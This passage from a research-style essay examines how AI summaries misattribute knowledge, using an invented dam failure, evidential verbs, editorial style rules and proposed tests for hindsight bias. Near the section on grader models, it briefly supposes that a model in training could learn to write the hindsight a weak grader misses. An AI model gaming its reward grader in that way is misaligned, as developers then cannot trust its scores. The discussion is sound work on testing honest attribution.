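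These lessons are about what to do next, and none of them describes what anybody knew. But a similar lesson about the dam, such as "the engineer underestimated the danger", could mislead a later summariser, because one failure doesn't show that the estimate of 1 in 10 was wrong.

### Models that stop at a date

If instructions can't reliably suppress a model's memory of what happened, researchers can train a chronologically limited model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of these models with yearly cutoffs. The developers also limit by date the data used later to teach the models to follow instructions. If the training text is dated correctly, such a model can't have learned what happened after its cutoff.

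The main drawback is that these models are less capable. Developers must train each one from scratch, which is expensive, so the models are small. *DatedGPT* compares its models with ordinary ones of roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues mention a larger series with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of dated text, but even those are much smaller than the models people use to summarise documents. A model whose training text stopped in November 1941 would have much less to learn from, since most digital text is recent.

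A small model that writes poor history may still be useful for comparison. Suppose researchers gave documents from before a 2021 disaster to two models from the same series, one with training data ending in 2020 and the other in 2024. If only the later model wrote that officials "knew", its training on material about the disaster would be a likely reason. The later model might just use "knew" more often in general, but the researchers could rule that out by repeating the test with invented events. Comparing a small model with an earlier cutoff to a leading commercial one would reveal much less, because the two differ in many other ways.

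For recent events, an ordinary model can serve the same purpose if its training text ends early enough. The official cutoff date isn't a reliable guide to when that text ends. Jia found that models' recall stopped as much as eight months before the date their developers gave, and in one case a month after it.

### From forecasts to verbs

None of these experiments counted how often a model wrote "knew" when the record supported only "feared". Most asked for the model's own forecast or decision. Using the outcome makes a forecast more accurate, so the instruction is the only reason not to use it. Summarizing what the engineer thought is a different task, because her memo records it. A model can copy "1 in 10" correctly even if its own estimate of the risk would have been much higher.

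Hindsight is therefore likely to distort a model's descriptions most where the record doesn't show what someone thought. The manager read the memo but left no reply, so a model has to infer what the manager thought. If the failure makes the memo look more alarming than it was, "the manager must have realized that the spillway would fail" will seem like a natural inference. The same model might still describe the engineer's view accurately.

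The outcome could also lead a model to understate what people knew. If the spillway had survived the flood, a model might write that the engineer "feared" the slab was cracked, as though the cracks had been a false alarm. Nakayashiki's results give some reason to think that good outcomes distort less than bad ones, but he tested choices between tools, not descriptions of people.

Another tendency could make models use "knew" too rarely, whatever the outcome. Alur and colleagues found that models' forecasts stay too close to 50 per cent. For example, a model may give 60 per cent when the evidence supports 85. A model that hedges as much about what people believed would write "suspected" where the record supports "knew". Nobody has measured which tendency is stronger in summaries.

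The hospital experiment comes closest to a summariser's situation, because its models had a complete record and had to answer as of an earlier moment. An editor can check for the models' most common error by comparing the date of each piece of evidence with the date of the knowledge it supposedly proves. If the inquiry tested pieces of the broken slab and found the concrete far too weak, that result can't show what the manager knew while the slab was still in place.

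## Which verb should a model choose, and how should it show its evidence?

An editor can check the date of a piece of evidence only if the summary identifies the evidence, and a writer can leave that out in English. "The slab cracked" is a complete sentence whether the writer saw it happen, worked it out from the rubble or heard it from a neighbour. Speakers of some other languages have to make clear which, and linguists call this marking evidentiality. Alexandra Aikhenvald estimated in a 2004 survey that about a quarter of the world's languages have some form of it in their grammar.

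Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, has four verb endings for the purpose. Each word in the table reports that something burned.

| Word | Ending | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|
| pʰa·bék-a | -a | Direct evidence, probably sight |
| pʰa·békʰ-ink'e | -ink'e | The speaker felt it |
| pʰa·bék-ine | -ine | The speaker saw circumstantial evidence |
| pʰa·békʰ-·le | -·le | Somebody told the speaker |

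English speakers can add "apparently", "reportedly" or "I hear that", but they don't have to. They can also confuse the source of a claim with confidence in it. "I see that he is coming" gives a source, while "I know that he is coming" expresses confidence. In the dam case, the inspection is the source of the claim about the cracks, and "1 in 10" is the engineer's estimate of the chance of failure. A summary needs both, because a thorough inspection can support a low estimate, and someone can be certain because of a rumour.

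### The writer's evidence and the engineer's

A statement about what someone knew depends on both the writer's evidence and that person's evidence. In "the engineer reportedly noticed that the slab was cracked", "reportedly" means the writer has the story second-hand, and "noticed" means the engineer saw the cracks herself.

The writer's evidence about what an engineer knew can be strong even when the engineer's own evidence was weak, and the reverse is also possible. If the writer has a letter in which the engineer repeats a rumour about cracks, the letter is good evidence that she was relying on a rumour, so "knew" would be wrong. If an anonymous former employee says the engineer measured the cracks herself, "knew" may be right, but the writer has weak evidence for it and needs to tell the reader that the claim comes from an anonymous former employee.

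Some phrases mention the writer's evidence without describing it. British broadcasters say "the BBC understands that" to introduce things their journalists have found out. Press Gazette's *BBC News staff told to stop using 'BBC understands' phrase* quotes an email in which a senior editor argued that the phrase has no use, because journalists should report a story if they know it is true and wait if they are unsure. That is sensible for breaking news, where another phone call may settle the matter. But nobody may ever find out what a dam manager thought on reading a memo, so it is better to publish and describe the evidence than to wait for certainty.

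### Verbs that carry evidence

According to Korotkova and Anand, every English verb that means "come to know" also implies something about how the person came to know it. "Notice", for example, implies perception. So "the engineer noticed that the slab was cracked" implies that she saw the crack herself, and a writer who knows only that she read the inspection results should write "learned".

They include "realize" in the group but don't tie it to one kind of evidence. Their example, "Murdoch is realizing that he's stuck with the monster he created", describes the last stages of a change of mind. Saying that a manager "was beginning to realize" the danger therefore implies that the danger was real and that the manager was nearly convinced of it, though the writer may have meant it as a cautious way to describe growing worry. If the record shows only worry, "was beginning to suspect" fits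 better.

Anand and Korotkova also explain why nobody would say that a company ordered an inspection "to find out that the slab was cracked". A company that intends to find something out doesn't believe it yet, but "find out that" would require the company to assume already that the slab was cracked. "To find out whether the slab was cracked" doesn't have this problem. A summariser can therefore use "whether" to describe what people were looking into without implying that they knew the answer.

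"Notice" and "realize" don't fit after "try to", even with "whether", because people can't notice or realize things on purpose. The choice of verb therefore affects how easily a criticism can be checked. "The manager did not try to find out whether the slab was safe" means that the manager didn't look, and a record of inspections could prove or disprove that. "The manager failed to realize that the slab was unsafe" means that the thought never occurred to the manager, which is much harder to document.

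Sometimes a verb of knowing mainly gives the speaker's source. Simons, in *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition* (2007), imagines someone asking where Louise went last week and hearing, "Henry discovered that she had a job interview at Princeton." The interview is the answer, and "Henry discovered" gives the source. The speaker presents the interview as news rather than taking it for granted, but is still committed to its truth. One can say that Henry, "entirely wrongly, is convinced" that Louise failed calculus, but not that he "entirely incorrectly, realized" it. Abrusán, in *Focus, Evidentiality and Soft triggers*, offers a way to predict when such verbs stop presupposing what follows them.

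"Know" is less suited to showing where a claim came from. If someone asks where Louise was yesterday, "Henry knows that she was in Princeton" is an odd reply. Simons thinks this is because a speaker who says "knows" is already fully committed to the claim, so mentioning Henry adds nothing. "I know from Henry that she was in Princeton" sounds much better because it gives a source. A summariser can do the same by writing "The engineer knew from the inspection that the slab was cracked". This is three words longer than the version without a source, but the reader can see what to check.

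These uses can mislead a model that searches documents. Suppose an inquiry report on why a spillway failed contains the sentence "Engineers discovered that the slab was cracked." Its author wanted to explain the failure and mentioned the engineers as the source. A user then asks when the company found out about the cracks, and the model quotes the sentence as evidence of early knowledge. But the engineers may have discovered the cracks after the failure, when they examined the rubble.

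In speech, "know" can also lend weight to a doubtful claim. In one transcript that Simons collected, a speaker at a university meeting describes a colleague's economic analysis and says that "what we know" is that each dollar of state support generates three or four more. That figure came from one analysis, so a faithful summary would attribute it to the economist and leave out "know".

### What editors look for

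Journalists have many rules about verbs, mostly verbs of saying. In the 2008 edition of its *Handbook of Journalism*, Reuters warns that "admit" implies earlier concealment or an element of guilt, and recommends "said". It tells reporters never to report an allegation without saying who made it. Oxford University Press's *Verbs to avoid for attribution* adds that "claimed" casts doubt on a source's remarks.

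The same textbook page tells reporters not to attribute statements with "believe", "feel", "hope" or "think", because they know only what their sources tell them. This rule would exclude "feared" unless the engineer had said that she was afraid, and it would usually exclude "knew" and "realized" too. The rule is too strict for historians. If a manager read the memo and sold his house below the dam the next week, that is good evidence that he was afraid, even if he never said so. But following the rule would still produce a better sentence, because "read the memo and sold his house" is more informative than "feared".

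A model that checks only its uses of "knew" will miss other words that can mislead readers about what people knew or did. Two other entries in the Reuters handbook cover such words, although neither entry is about knowledge. Reuters distinguishes "anticipate" from "expect" because someone who anticipates an event also takes precautions against it. By that standard, "the company anticipated the failure" would be wrong if the company made no repairs. Reuters also asks writers to use "as" sparingly when they join two events. "Managers cut the repair budget as cracks spread through the spillway" suggests that the managers saw the cracks spreading, even though it has no verb of knowing. "Ignored" has a similar effect, because people can only ignore a warning that they received.

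Wikipedia's guidance on "words to watch" warns editors that "revealed" and "pointed out" can imply that a statement is true, that "claimed" can make it look doubtful and that "admitted" can suggest guilt. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, studied which words Wikipedia's editors change. They took 7,464 articles that had been involved in disputes over neutrality, extracted 16,819 short edits whose comments mentioned "POV" ("point of view") and classified a sample of 100 edits.

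| What the editor changed | Share of sample (%) |
|---|---|
| One-sided terms, such as "liberated" for "captured" | 38 |
| Words that imply something further, such as "murdered" for "killed" | 25 |
| Intensifiers, such as "fantastic" | 19 |
| Verbs of asserting, such as "claimed" or "pointed out" | 11 |
| Hedges, such as "may" | 4 |
| Factive verbs, such as "realized" or "revealed" | 3 |

In one of the factive examples, an editor replaced "He realized that" with "His stand was that" in a sentence claiming that the oppression of black people had mainly economic causes. In another, "revealed" became "indicated" in a sentence about research on an effect of meditation. One editor replaced "pointed out" with "said", but another made the opposite kind of change, from "states" to "points out", because writers can also cast doubt on things that everyone accepts.

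If the 100 edits were a random sample, 3 in 100 would be consistent with a true share of roughly 1 to 8.5 per cent. False uses of "knew" could still be common even if the share of edits is small. Recasens and colleagues treat a factive verb as unbiased when the community accepts the clause after it as true. "The company knew the spillway would fail" passes that test, so Wikipedia's editors would have little reason to change it.

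The team also trained a program to find the biased word in a sentence. Its first choice was right 34 per cent of the time, and the biased word was among its top three choices 59 per cent of the time. People did only slightly better, so editors are unlikely to spot such words reliably by eye. *Neutralizing* software also rewrites the sentence. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) opens with a sentence in which a speaker "exposed" John McCain as unprincipled, and the system replaces the factive verb with a neutral one. That correction is right for a disputed opinion, but it would weaken a true statement such as "the engineer knew that the slab was cracked", and a program given only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases.

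### What developers tell their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to be calibrated about its own confidence and not to create false impressions on purpose through "technically true statements or selective framings". In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty where appropriate and not to mislead users, and it counts withholding important context as "lying by omission".

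Neither company gives a rule for choosing between "knew" and "feared". Their instructions on calibration concern the model's confidence, not the engineer's. A model can be rightly certain that the spillway failed and still misreport what she thought. The instructions on misleading people are more relevant, since "the company knew" can mislead even when every word has some basis in the files. But both companies focus mainly on deliberate deception, and a model that picks up "knew" from an earlier summary isn't trying to deceive anyone, so developers would need to add a more specific instruction.

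### A procedure

The specific rule could be a short series of steps for any sentence about what someone knew, believed or feared:

1. Name the person, the date and the document.
2. State the complement as the record states it.
3. Keep any probability, along with its time limit and conditions.
4. Choose the verb that fits the evidence of the person's state of mind.
5. Put whatever people learned later in a separate sentence, in the narrator's voice.

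The order matters because each of the first three steps narrows the choice of verb. A writer who has replaced "the company" with "the manager" and "would fail" with "could fail in a large flood" is much less tempted to exaggerate.

The first step also applies to denials. If the record shows that the board never read the memo, a model should write that instead of "The board did not know about the cracks." The claim about knowledge covers the minds of several people, and a manager might have told one of them over lunch.

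The third step needs more care than it seems to. The engineer's figure was 1 in 10 over ten years, so "a 1 in 10 chance of failure" with no time limit could make readers think that she expected one within months. Leaving out the flood can mislead them in the other direction. Suppose that the spillway could fail only in a large flood, and that the chance of one such flood in the decade was 1 in 5. Her estimate then implies that if the flood came, the chance of failure was

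0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

So anyone who accepted her figures and then heard that a large flood was coming should have put the risk at about 1 in 2. A summary that quotes "1 in 10" for the night of the flood would understate the danger that person knew about. The 1 in 5 is invented, but the same problem arises with any estimate that depends on an uncertain event.

In the fourth step, a model can match its wording to the kind of evidence it has. The examples below could fit different records, and some would need more evidence than the dam record contains.

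| What the record shows | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| The person had a sound finding and accepted it | "knew from the inspection that the slab was cracked" |
| The person saw it, on a known date | "noticed the cracks on 3 March" |
| The person changed their mind at a known point | "realized, on reading the memo, that the spillway could fail" |
| The person gave a figure | "put the chance of failure at 1 in 10 over ten years" |
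| The person thought it likely | "expected the spillway to fail" |
| The person was certain, with poor grounds | "was convinced that the spillway would fail" |
| The person expressed worry, without a figure | "said that she feared a failure" |
| The person read a document, and nothing shows what they made of it | "read a memo warning that the spillway could fail" |
| No evidence either way | "no surviving document shows whether the board knew" |

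This table suits writers better than the law's grades of knowledge, because a writer can describe a state of mind without deciding which offence it would fit.

The fifth step is partly about grammar. In "the engineer described cracks that would destroy the spillway", readers can take "would destroy" as her forecast or as the narrator's hindsight. Splitting the sentence removes the ambiguity: "The engineer described the cracks. Fourteen months later, the spillway failed."

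For the cracks, the procedure gives "The engineer knew from the inspection that the slab was cracked." For the failure, it gives "The manager had been told of a 1 in 10 chance that the spillway would fail within ten years." An active version is better still, because it also identifies the engineer. A full summary might read:

> An inspection found cracks in the spillway slab. The engineer wrote to a manager that the spillway "could fail in a large flood" and put the chance at 1 in 10 over ten years. The manager read the memo, but no reply survives. The board never read it. The spillway failed fourteen months later.

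The only statement here about anyone's state of mind is the engineer's estimate, which she wrote down herself. The summary still reflects badly on the manager, who had a warning and left no sign of acting on it. A reader may well conclude that the manager knew the spillway could fail. That inference is reasonable, and the reader can see the evidence for it.

### Is caution the right default?

A model designer might, with good reason, prefer a simpler rule, such as using the weaker verb whenever there is doubt. A false "knew" can ruin a person's reputation, readers seldom have the files to check it, and later models may repeat it. Writing that the manager "was told" also lets readers ask whether the manager believed what they heard, whereas "knew" implies that they did.

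But the weaker verb can be just as false. Exxon's scientists had measured the build-up of carbon dioxide, so it would be wrong to write that they "feared" it. A weaker verb can also protect people who did know from blame, and "believed" can hint that they were wrong.

Markers of evidence can also protect people from blame. The linguist Lev Michael recorded an example in Nanti, a language of the Peruvian Amazon. When asked how her daughter had been accidentally burned, a mother used *ka*, a marker that means roughly "presumably", and Michael analysed it as a way to deflect blame. The word "reportedly" in "There were reportedly concerns about the slab" could likewise deflect blame from a company whose own engineer wrote those concerns down.

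Requiring written proof of belief also favours people who write little. An engineer who puts her doubts in a memo leaves written evidence of what she knew, while a manager who answers everything by telephone does not. If a model writes "knew" only where it finds a written statement of belief, it will say that junior staff knew of the danger and that their superiors merely received warnings. To avoid this, the model has to consider what people did. If the manager moved the company's own vehicles out of the valley on the night of the flood, that would be good evidence that the manager took the danger seriously, and the summary should mention it.

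Describing the evidence avoids both errors but takes more words. "The company knew the spillway would fail" is seven words long, while "An engineer told a manager the spillway had a 1 in 10 chance of failing within ten years" is eighteen. The extra length matters little in a ten-page report, but a reader who has asked for three sentences about a whole disaster will notice it.

A rough calculation shows when the longer version is worth using. Let *q* be the probability that the manager believed the memo, and suppose that both kinds of error are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each. "The manager knew that the spillway could fail" then has an expected loss of 1 − *q*, and a short sentence that implies the manager didn't know has an expected loss of *q*. A longer sentence that lays out the evidence avoids both errors but takes more time to read, which we can count as a loss of *c*. It is the best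 choice when *c* is smaller than both *q* and 1 − *q*.

With *q* at 0.6, the better of the two short sentences has an expected loss of 0.4, so the longer one is probably worth reading. With *q* at 0.98, as it might be if the manager had replied "Agreed, it could go in a flood", the expected loss from writing "knew" is only 0.02, and further explanation would waste the reader's time. Nobody can measure *q* exactly, and an accusation of a crime would justify a larger penalty for over-attribution. Still, the calculation suggests that a model should explain the evidence where it is mixed and write a plain "knew" where it is strong, instead of adding "reportedly" or "appears to have" everywhere.

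Writers can also save space by describing the evidence once. After stating that the engineer estimated a 1 in 10 chance over ten years, they can write "her estimate". In a chatbot's answer, a link to the memo can replace a description of where the memo came from, but the answer still needs the names and the figure because many readers won't open the link.

### Headlines

A headline has no room for a date, a document and a probability, and many people read only the headline. Models write a lot of text this short, including titles, notifications and one-line answers.

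"Reportedly" adds only one word. Anand and Korotkova quote a Washington Post example, "Florida reportedly bans term 'climate change'". In French, the verb form alone can do this. "Il a reconnu sa culpabilité" means that he has admitted his guilt, and "il aurait reconnu sa culpabilité" means that he has reportedly admitted it. But these devices describe the writer's evidence. "Company reportedly knew spillway would fail" suggests that the source might be unreliable, when the source is a good memo and the problem is the words "knew" and "would". Putting "knew" in quotation marks is no better unless somebody said it, and even then the headline doesn't identify the speaker.

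Changing the subject and the complement works better. "Engineer warned manager spillway could fail" is accurate and only one word longer than "Company knew spillway would fail". It leaves out the 1 in 10 figure, so some readers will imagine a more urgent warning than the engineer gave. The first sentence of the article should therefore give the figure. For the cracks, "Engineer knew spillway slab was cracked" is also six words and needs no hedge.

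If there is room for only four words, "Spillway failed after warning" is true and makes no claim about what anyone believed. But it leaves out the manager, so a model should say more when a user asks who knew.

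## How can honest attribution be trained and tested?

A developer who gives a model the five steps for choosing a verb still has to test whether the model follows them. An ordinary fact-check can miss a false "knew", so a better test is to give the model the same record with two different endings and see whether its account of what people knew changes. Nobody seems to have tried this with verbs of knowing, so the test is a proposal, although researchers have used parts of it.

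### One record, two endings

One test uses two versions of the dam record in which every document from before the flood is identical. The spillway fails in one version and holds against an equally large flood in the other. For each version, the model answers the question "What did the engineer think about the spillway before the flood?" In both, she wrote in her memo that the spillway had a 1 in 10 chance of failing over ten years, so both answers should credit her with the same belief.

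The tester should invent the events, because a model may remember how a real case ended. A third version that stops before the flood is also useful. If the model's answers to the other two versions differ, the tester can compare them with its answer to this one to see whether the spillway's failure made the engineer look more certain or its survival made her look less certain.

The engineer's estimate of the risk should also vary, from 1 in 10 in some records to 9 in 10 in others. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) used a similar design, varying the recorded outcomes of past cases independently of their facts. By varying both the estimate and the ending, a tester can tell which of them the model's answer depends on.

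The test works for the engineer because her estimate is on record. The manager left no reply to the memo, so the failure may be some evidence of what the manager thought. A careful writer could therefore reasonably give different answers about the manager in the two versions.

### Why counting "knew" proves little

The simplest measure would be how often the model writes "knew" in each version, but that count would differ even for a careful writer, because nobody can correctly write that the engineer "knew the spillway would fail" if it held. For example, a careful writer might summarise 100 pairs of records, in 20 of which the engineer was practically certain of a failure, with good reason. The writer would use "knew it would fail" in those 20 failure versions and "was certain it would fail" in the 20 matching versions where the spillway held. The count for "knew" would be 20 to 0, although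 the writer gave each engineer the same confidence both times.

The count can also miss a bias. If a model writes "feared" when the spillway held and "expected" when it failed, it never uses "knew", so it scores 0 to 0.

One way around this is to use facts that were true before the flood in both versions. If the slab was already cracked, a writer can say that the engineer "knew that the slab was cracked" with either ending. If the model writes this after a failure but writes that she "was worried about possible cracks" after a safe flood, the ending has changed how it describes her earlier knowledge, which the flood couldn't affect.

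The record should also include a fact that nobody knew in time. Suppose that in both versions, laboratory tests after the flood show that the concrete was far too weak. If a model writes that the engineer "knew the concrete was weak", it credits her with information that came only from those later tests. It can make this mistake with either ending.

The second measure relies on readers. Each reader sees one summary and estimates how likely the engineer thought a failure was, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). This measure covers any wording, including summaries with no verb of knowing. The outcome shift is then

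outcome shift = mean inferred confidence in the failure version − mean inferred confidence in the no-failure version,

and the target is zero. Suppose readers infer an average confidence of 0.60 from the summaries written after a failure and 0.15 from those written after a safe flood. The outcome shift is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, although the engineer's recorded estimate was 0.10 both times.

Some of that shift may come from the readers' own hindsight bias. To measure how much, a tester can show new readers what the model wrote about the engineer in the no-failure version and tell them that the spillway failed. If their average is 0.20 instead of 0.15, the readers' bias accounts for 0.05 of the shift and the model's wording for the other 0.40.

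A good test also needs many different records. If the shift varies between records with a standard deviation of 0.3, a tester needs (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.05)² ≈ 138 records to estimate the average to within 0.05. Repeating runs on the same few records does not make up for having too few. Kwon learned this when he tested ways to store doubts in a model's notes. With ten claims, all about office work, the format he favoured seemed to help two models by only 3.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. With 60 more varied claims, the same two models gained more than 15 points.

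### Scoring both kinds of error

A model can have an outcome shift of zero and still be wrong about everybody. If it writes "there were some concerns" in every summary, readers will infer the same modest confidence whatever the ending, and whatever the engineer thought. The test therefore has to compare each summary with the record, and it has to score the two kinds of error separately:

- Over-attribution is the amount by which the inferred confidence exceeds the recorded confidence, or zero if it doesn't.
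- Under-attribution is the amount by which the inferred confidence falls short of the recorded confidence, or zero if it doesn't.

The next table applies these scores to four imaginary models. Each model summarises two records, one where the engineer put the risk at 0.10 and one where the engineer put it at 0.90, and each record has two versions with different endings. Depending on the ending, the first model's summaries lead readers to infer that the first engineer's estimate was 0.60 or 0.15, and that the second's was 0.95 or 0.50. The other three models ignore the ending.

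| What the model does | Outcome shift | Over-attribution | Under-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the ending influence its wording | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Always writes "had some concerns" (readers infer 0.30) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Always writes "was nearly certain" (readers infer 0.90) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Gives the recorded figure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always hedges has no outcome shift and the lowest over-attribution of the three models that make mistakes, so a developer who worried only about false accusations would choose it. But it also has the worst under-attribution score in the table. For example, it describes an engineer who was 90 per cent sure as having "some concerns".

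A model could also avoid both errors by not mentioning the engineer. Readers should therefore be able to answer "I can't tell from the summary", and the tester should report how often they do. That answer is right when the record doesn't show what someone thought, but it counts as a failure by the model when the record does.

### Whose certainty?

Some testers will want trained annotators to label the summaries as well, because readers' estimates are slow and expensive to collect. FactBank, a collection of 208 news documents, is a good example to follow. Saurí and Pustejovsky's *From structure to interpretation* describes how its annotators labelled 8,837 events by how certain each one was. They labelled each event separately for each source, meaning the writer and anyone whose view the writer reports.

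Saurí (2008), in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, compares sentences about AT&T. In "AT&T said it would double its assets", AT&T is certain and the writer is uncommitted. In "AT&T knew it would double its assets", both are certain. If AT&T "did not know" it, the writer is certain and AT&T is uncommitted.

The same scheme works for the dam.

| Sentence | Writer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer said that the spillway could fail | Uncommitted | Possible |
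| The engineer feared that the spillway would fail | Uncommitted | Possible |
| The engineer was convinced that the spillway would fail | Uncommitted | Certain |
| The engineer knew that the spillway would fail | Certain | Certain |
| The engineer did not know that the spillway would fail | Certain | Uncommitted |

These labels avoid the problem with counting "knew", because "knew" and "was convinced" have the same label for the engineer but different labels for the writer. A tester who compares only the engineer's labels won't penalise a model for using "knew" after a failure and "was convinced" after a safe flood. An annotator can also label the memo, where the engineer's view is "possible". Any summary that raises this to "certain" overstates the engineer's certainty.

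Saurí also told annotators not to use what they knew about the events themselves, or even what the surrounding sentences reported. This keeps hindsight out of the labels. The annotators' agreement score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Saurí and Pustejovsky contrast this with an earlier project that sorted statements into five levels of certainty, where agreement was 0.15 at first and 0.41 after the annotators received stricter instructions.

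FactBank has only three levels of certainty, "possible", "probable" and "certain", so it can't distinguish a 1 in 10 risk from a 1 in 4 risk. It also doesn't record a person's evidence, so "knew" and "was convinced" look the same in the engineer's column. A version for testing attribution would need another column for her evidence.

Trained annotators may also read more strictly than the public. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2021) describes two projects in which ordinary readers relabelled part of FactBank. These readers often took what somebody "said" as fact where the trained annotators had marked the writer as uncommitted to it. A test needs labels from both groups, because a summary can be defensible word by word and still leave most readers with the wrong idea.

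*The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) shows how to collect ordinary readers' judgments. At least eight people read each of 1,200 short passages and rated how certain the speaker was that the clause after the verb was true, from −3 (certain it was false) to +3 (certain it was true). Each questionnaire included two passages with obvious answers, and the team discarded the ratings of anyone who got either one wrong.

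For 558 of the passages, other people rated the speaker's certainty without seeing the sentence that contained the verb. The same control would help test the dam summary. If readers still think the engineer was nearly certain after the tester removes the sentence with the verb, they must be getting that impression from the rest of the summary, perhaps because her memo is in the first line.

The ratings can't test attribution because they measure the speaker's certainty, not the character's. The collection also has no plain affirmative sentences, and only 3 of its passages use "fear", compared with 133 for "know" and 29 for "realize". A tester could copy the method and change the question to "How certain was the engineer?"

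De Marneffe and colleagues also found that whether a verb was factive explained only about as much of the variation in ratings as whether its subject was "I", "you" or somebody else. The particular verb explained nearly twice as much, but still less than half. In two thirds of the passages they analysed, some readers thought the speaker was committed to the clause being true and others didn't. A program that scored summaries with a fixed value for each verb would therefore often be wrong about what readers infer.

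### Can a model do the grading?

Training usually needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers often use a model to grade. The best evidence on whether models can spot hindsight comes from *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026). Two trained annotators went through 50 English news articles and marked passages that could trigger any of nine biases in a reader, including hindsight bias.

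BAIT's codebook defines a hindsight passage as one that presents a known outcome as having been obvious or predictable beforehand. The signs include phrases like "anyone could have seen this coming" and "they should have known", and citing early warnings while leaving out the doubts people had at the time. A retrospective passage that includes the earlier uncertainty doesn't count. In their final labels, the annotators marked hindsight passages in 11 of the 50 articles.

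The two annotators agreed fairly well about which articles contained hindsight bias. Their score of 0.63, on the same kind of scale as FactBank's, was the highest for any of the nine biases. But their agreement on the exact passages was the lowest of the nine, at 0.33 on a measure of word overlap. If both had marked the same number of words, they would have had only a third of those words in common. People can evidently sense that an article makes an outcome look obvious without agreeing on which words have that effect.

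Fettach and De Bie then tested six models. Even with ten annotated articles as examples, the models found hindsight in only 7.5 articles on average. Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 1.7, and its accuracy score implies that it correctly identified about one of the 11 articles. The other five models scored higher, between 0.42 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

The models reported biases that have obvious verbal signs too often. On average, they found a bias towards negative information in 39 articles, while the annotators found it in 23. Many of the passages they wrongly marked contained a negative word but didn't give bad news undue weight. Hindsight has fewer obvious verbal signs, which may be why the models missed it.

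These results don't show the limit of what models can do. Each model received a one-line definition of each bias instead of the full codebook, and the researchers didn't switch on any reasoning mode. Eleven articles is also a small sample, and several of the models now have successors.

Still, a developer shouldn't ask a grader model whether a summary "contains hindsight" and trust the answer. A grader that misses most hindsight would approve most bad summaries. If a developer used its answers as a reward, the model in training could learn to write the kinds of hindsight the grader misses.

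BAIT's codebook also wouldn't catch the most important mistake here, a false "knew that". Its list of signs doesn't include a plain "knew that", and its annotators saw only the article. They couldn't tell from the sentence "the company knew the spillway would fail" alone that it is false. The grader also needs the memo and a narrower question, such as "How likely did the engineer think a failure was, according to this memo?", followed by the same question about the summary. A program can then compare the two answers. People should check a sample, because even this task involves judgment, and Park and colleagues' model judges often disagreed with each other.

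If the events are real, a grader may also have learned how they ended. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in ratings of healthcare news. It compared current models with a rater based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained on 18,604 news records from before 2020. That rater had no training data about later events, but when it read summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, its ratings could still reflect information from GPT-5.4-mini's training. Such a rater is useful for testing attribution because if a grader trained only on text from before a disaster reads a summary and concludes that officials were sure the disaster was coming, that impression must have come from the summary.

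Alur and colleagues use a grading prompt to have a model check forecasts for foreknowledge by looking for statements of the actual result or later events described in the past tense. In the version that stops before the flood, this would catch a summary that leaks the ending. But the model is supposed to flag only clear cases, so a summary that just changed "feared" to "expected" would pass.

Models could also partly replace the readers who estimate the engineer's confidence. In Trott and colleagues' false-belief stories, the word "thinks" affected people and a typical model about equally, but whether a character had seen an object move affected people much more than it affected the model. A model may therefore be a reasonable substitute for readers when testing how they respond to a verb, but a poor one when testing whether they notice that the board never read the memo.

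### Labelled fields

Kwon's experiment on notes is the closest anyone has come to testing a remedy. He wrote each of 60 claims in two formats, with its source and degree of doubt either in brackets after the claim or on separate lines labeled "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model then had to shorten eight notes, including the test claim, to a total of 25 words, or 12 in a harder version. Another session of the same model read the result and judged whether it presented the claim as a fact, presented it as doubtful or left it out.

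| Model | Doubt survived in brackets (%) | Doubt survived in labelled fields (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4 | 30.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8 | 56.1 |

The improvement was spread across many claims. On Haiku, labelled fields did better for 37 claims and brackets for 2, with 21 ties. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published his prediction and ran the test on Haiku again. The doubt survived 13.1 per cent of the time in brackets and 28.6 per cent in labelled fields.

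He also tried other formats to find out why the fields worked. Adding labels helped both models, but making the note longer didn't help either of them. Writing the doubt as a full sentence instead of a short phrase helped Haiku by 12.5 points but made almost no difference to Sonnet. He couldn't detect a difference between labelled fields and plain sentences such as "This came from the engineer. It is unconfirmed." The main lesson may be to keep doubts out of brackets.

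An earlier pilot suggests that notes are hard to repair afterwards. Kwon had a program detect lost doubts and prompt the model to restore them. The model rewrote 8 of 10 notes, but none of the final verdicts changed. Reading the eight notes gave Kwon the idea for labelled fields. In four of them, the model had put the doubt back in brackets, then dropped it when shortening the notes. In the other four, the model had put the doubt on a labelled line, and it survived in three.

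These experiments tested only very short notes, not summaries of events, on two older models from one developer. Kwon reports that the benefit was small when the model had more room. Even with labelled fields, Haiku left out the doubt about 70 per cent of the time, often because it dropped the whole claim. The format also worked badly when sources disagreed, because "SOURCE" had space for only one. In one claim, the sales team said that the Helsinki office managed a client, while the account plan listed Berlin.

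### Who knew what, before the prose

Before writing a summary, a model could apply the same idea by filling in a table of who knew what. No experiment has tested this for verbs of knowing. For the dam, the table might look like this:

| Person | Clause | Confidence at the time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The slab was cracked | Certain | Inspection |
| Engineer | The spillway would fail within ten years | 1 in 10 | Her memo |
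| Manager | The spillway could fail in a large flood | Unknown | Read the memo; no reply survives |
| Board | The spillway could fail in a large flood | Unknown | Never read the memo |

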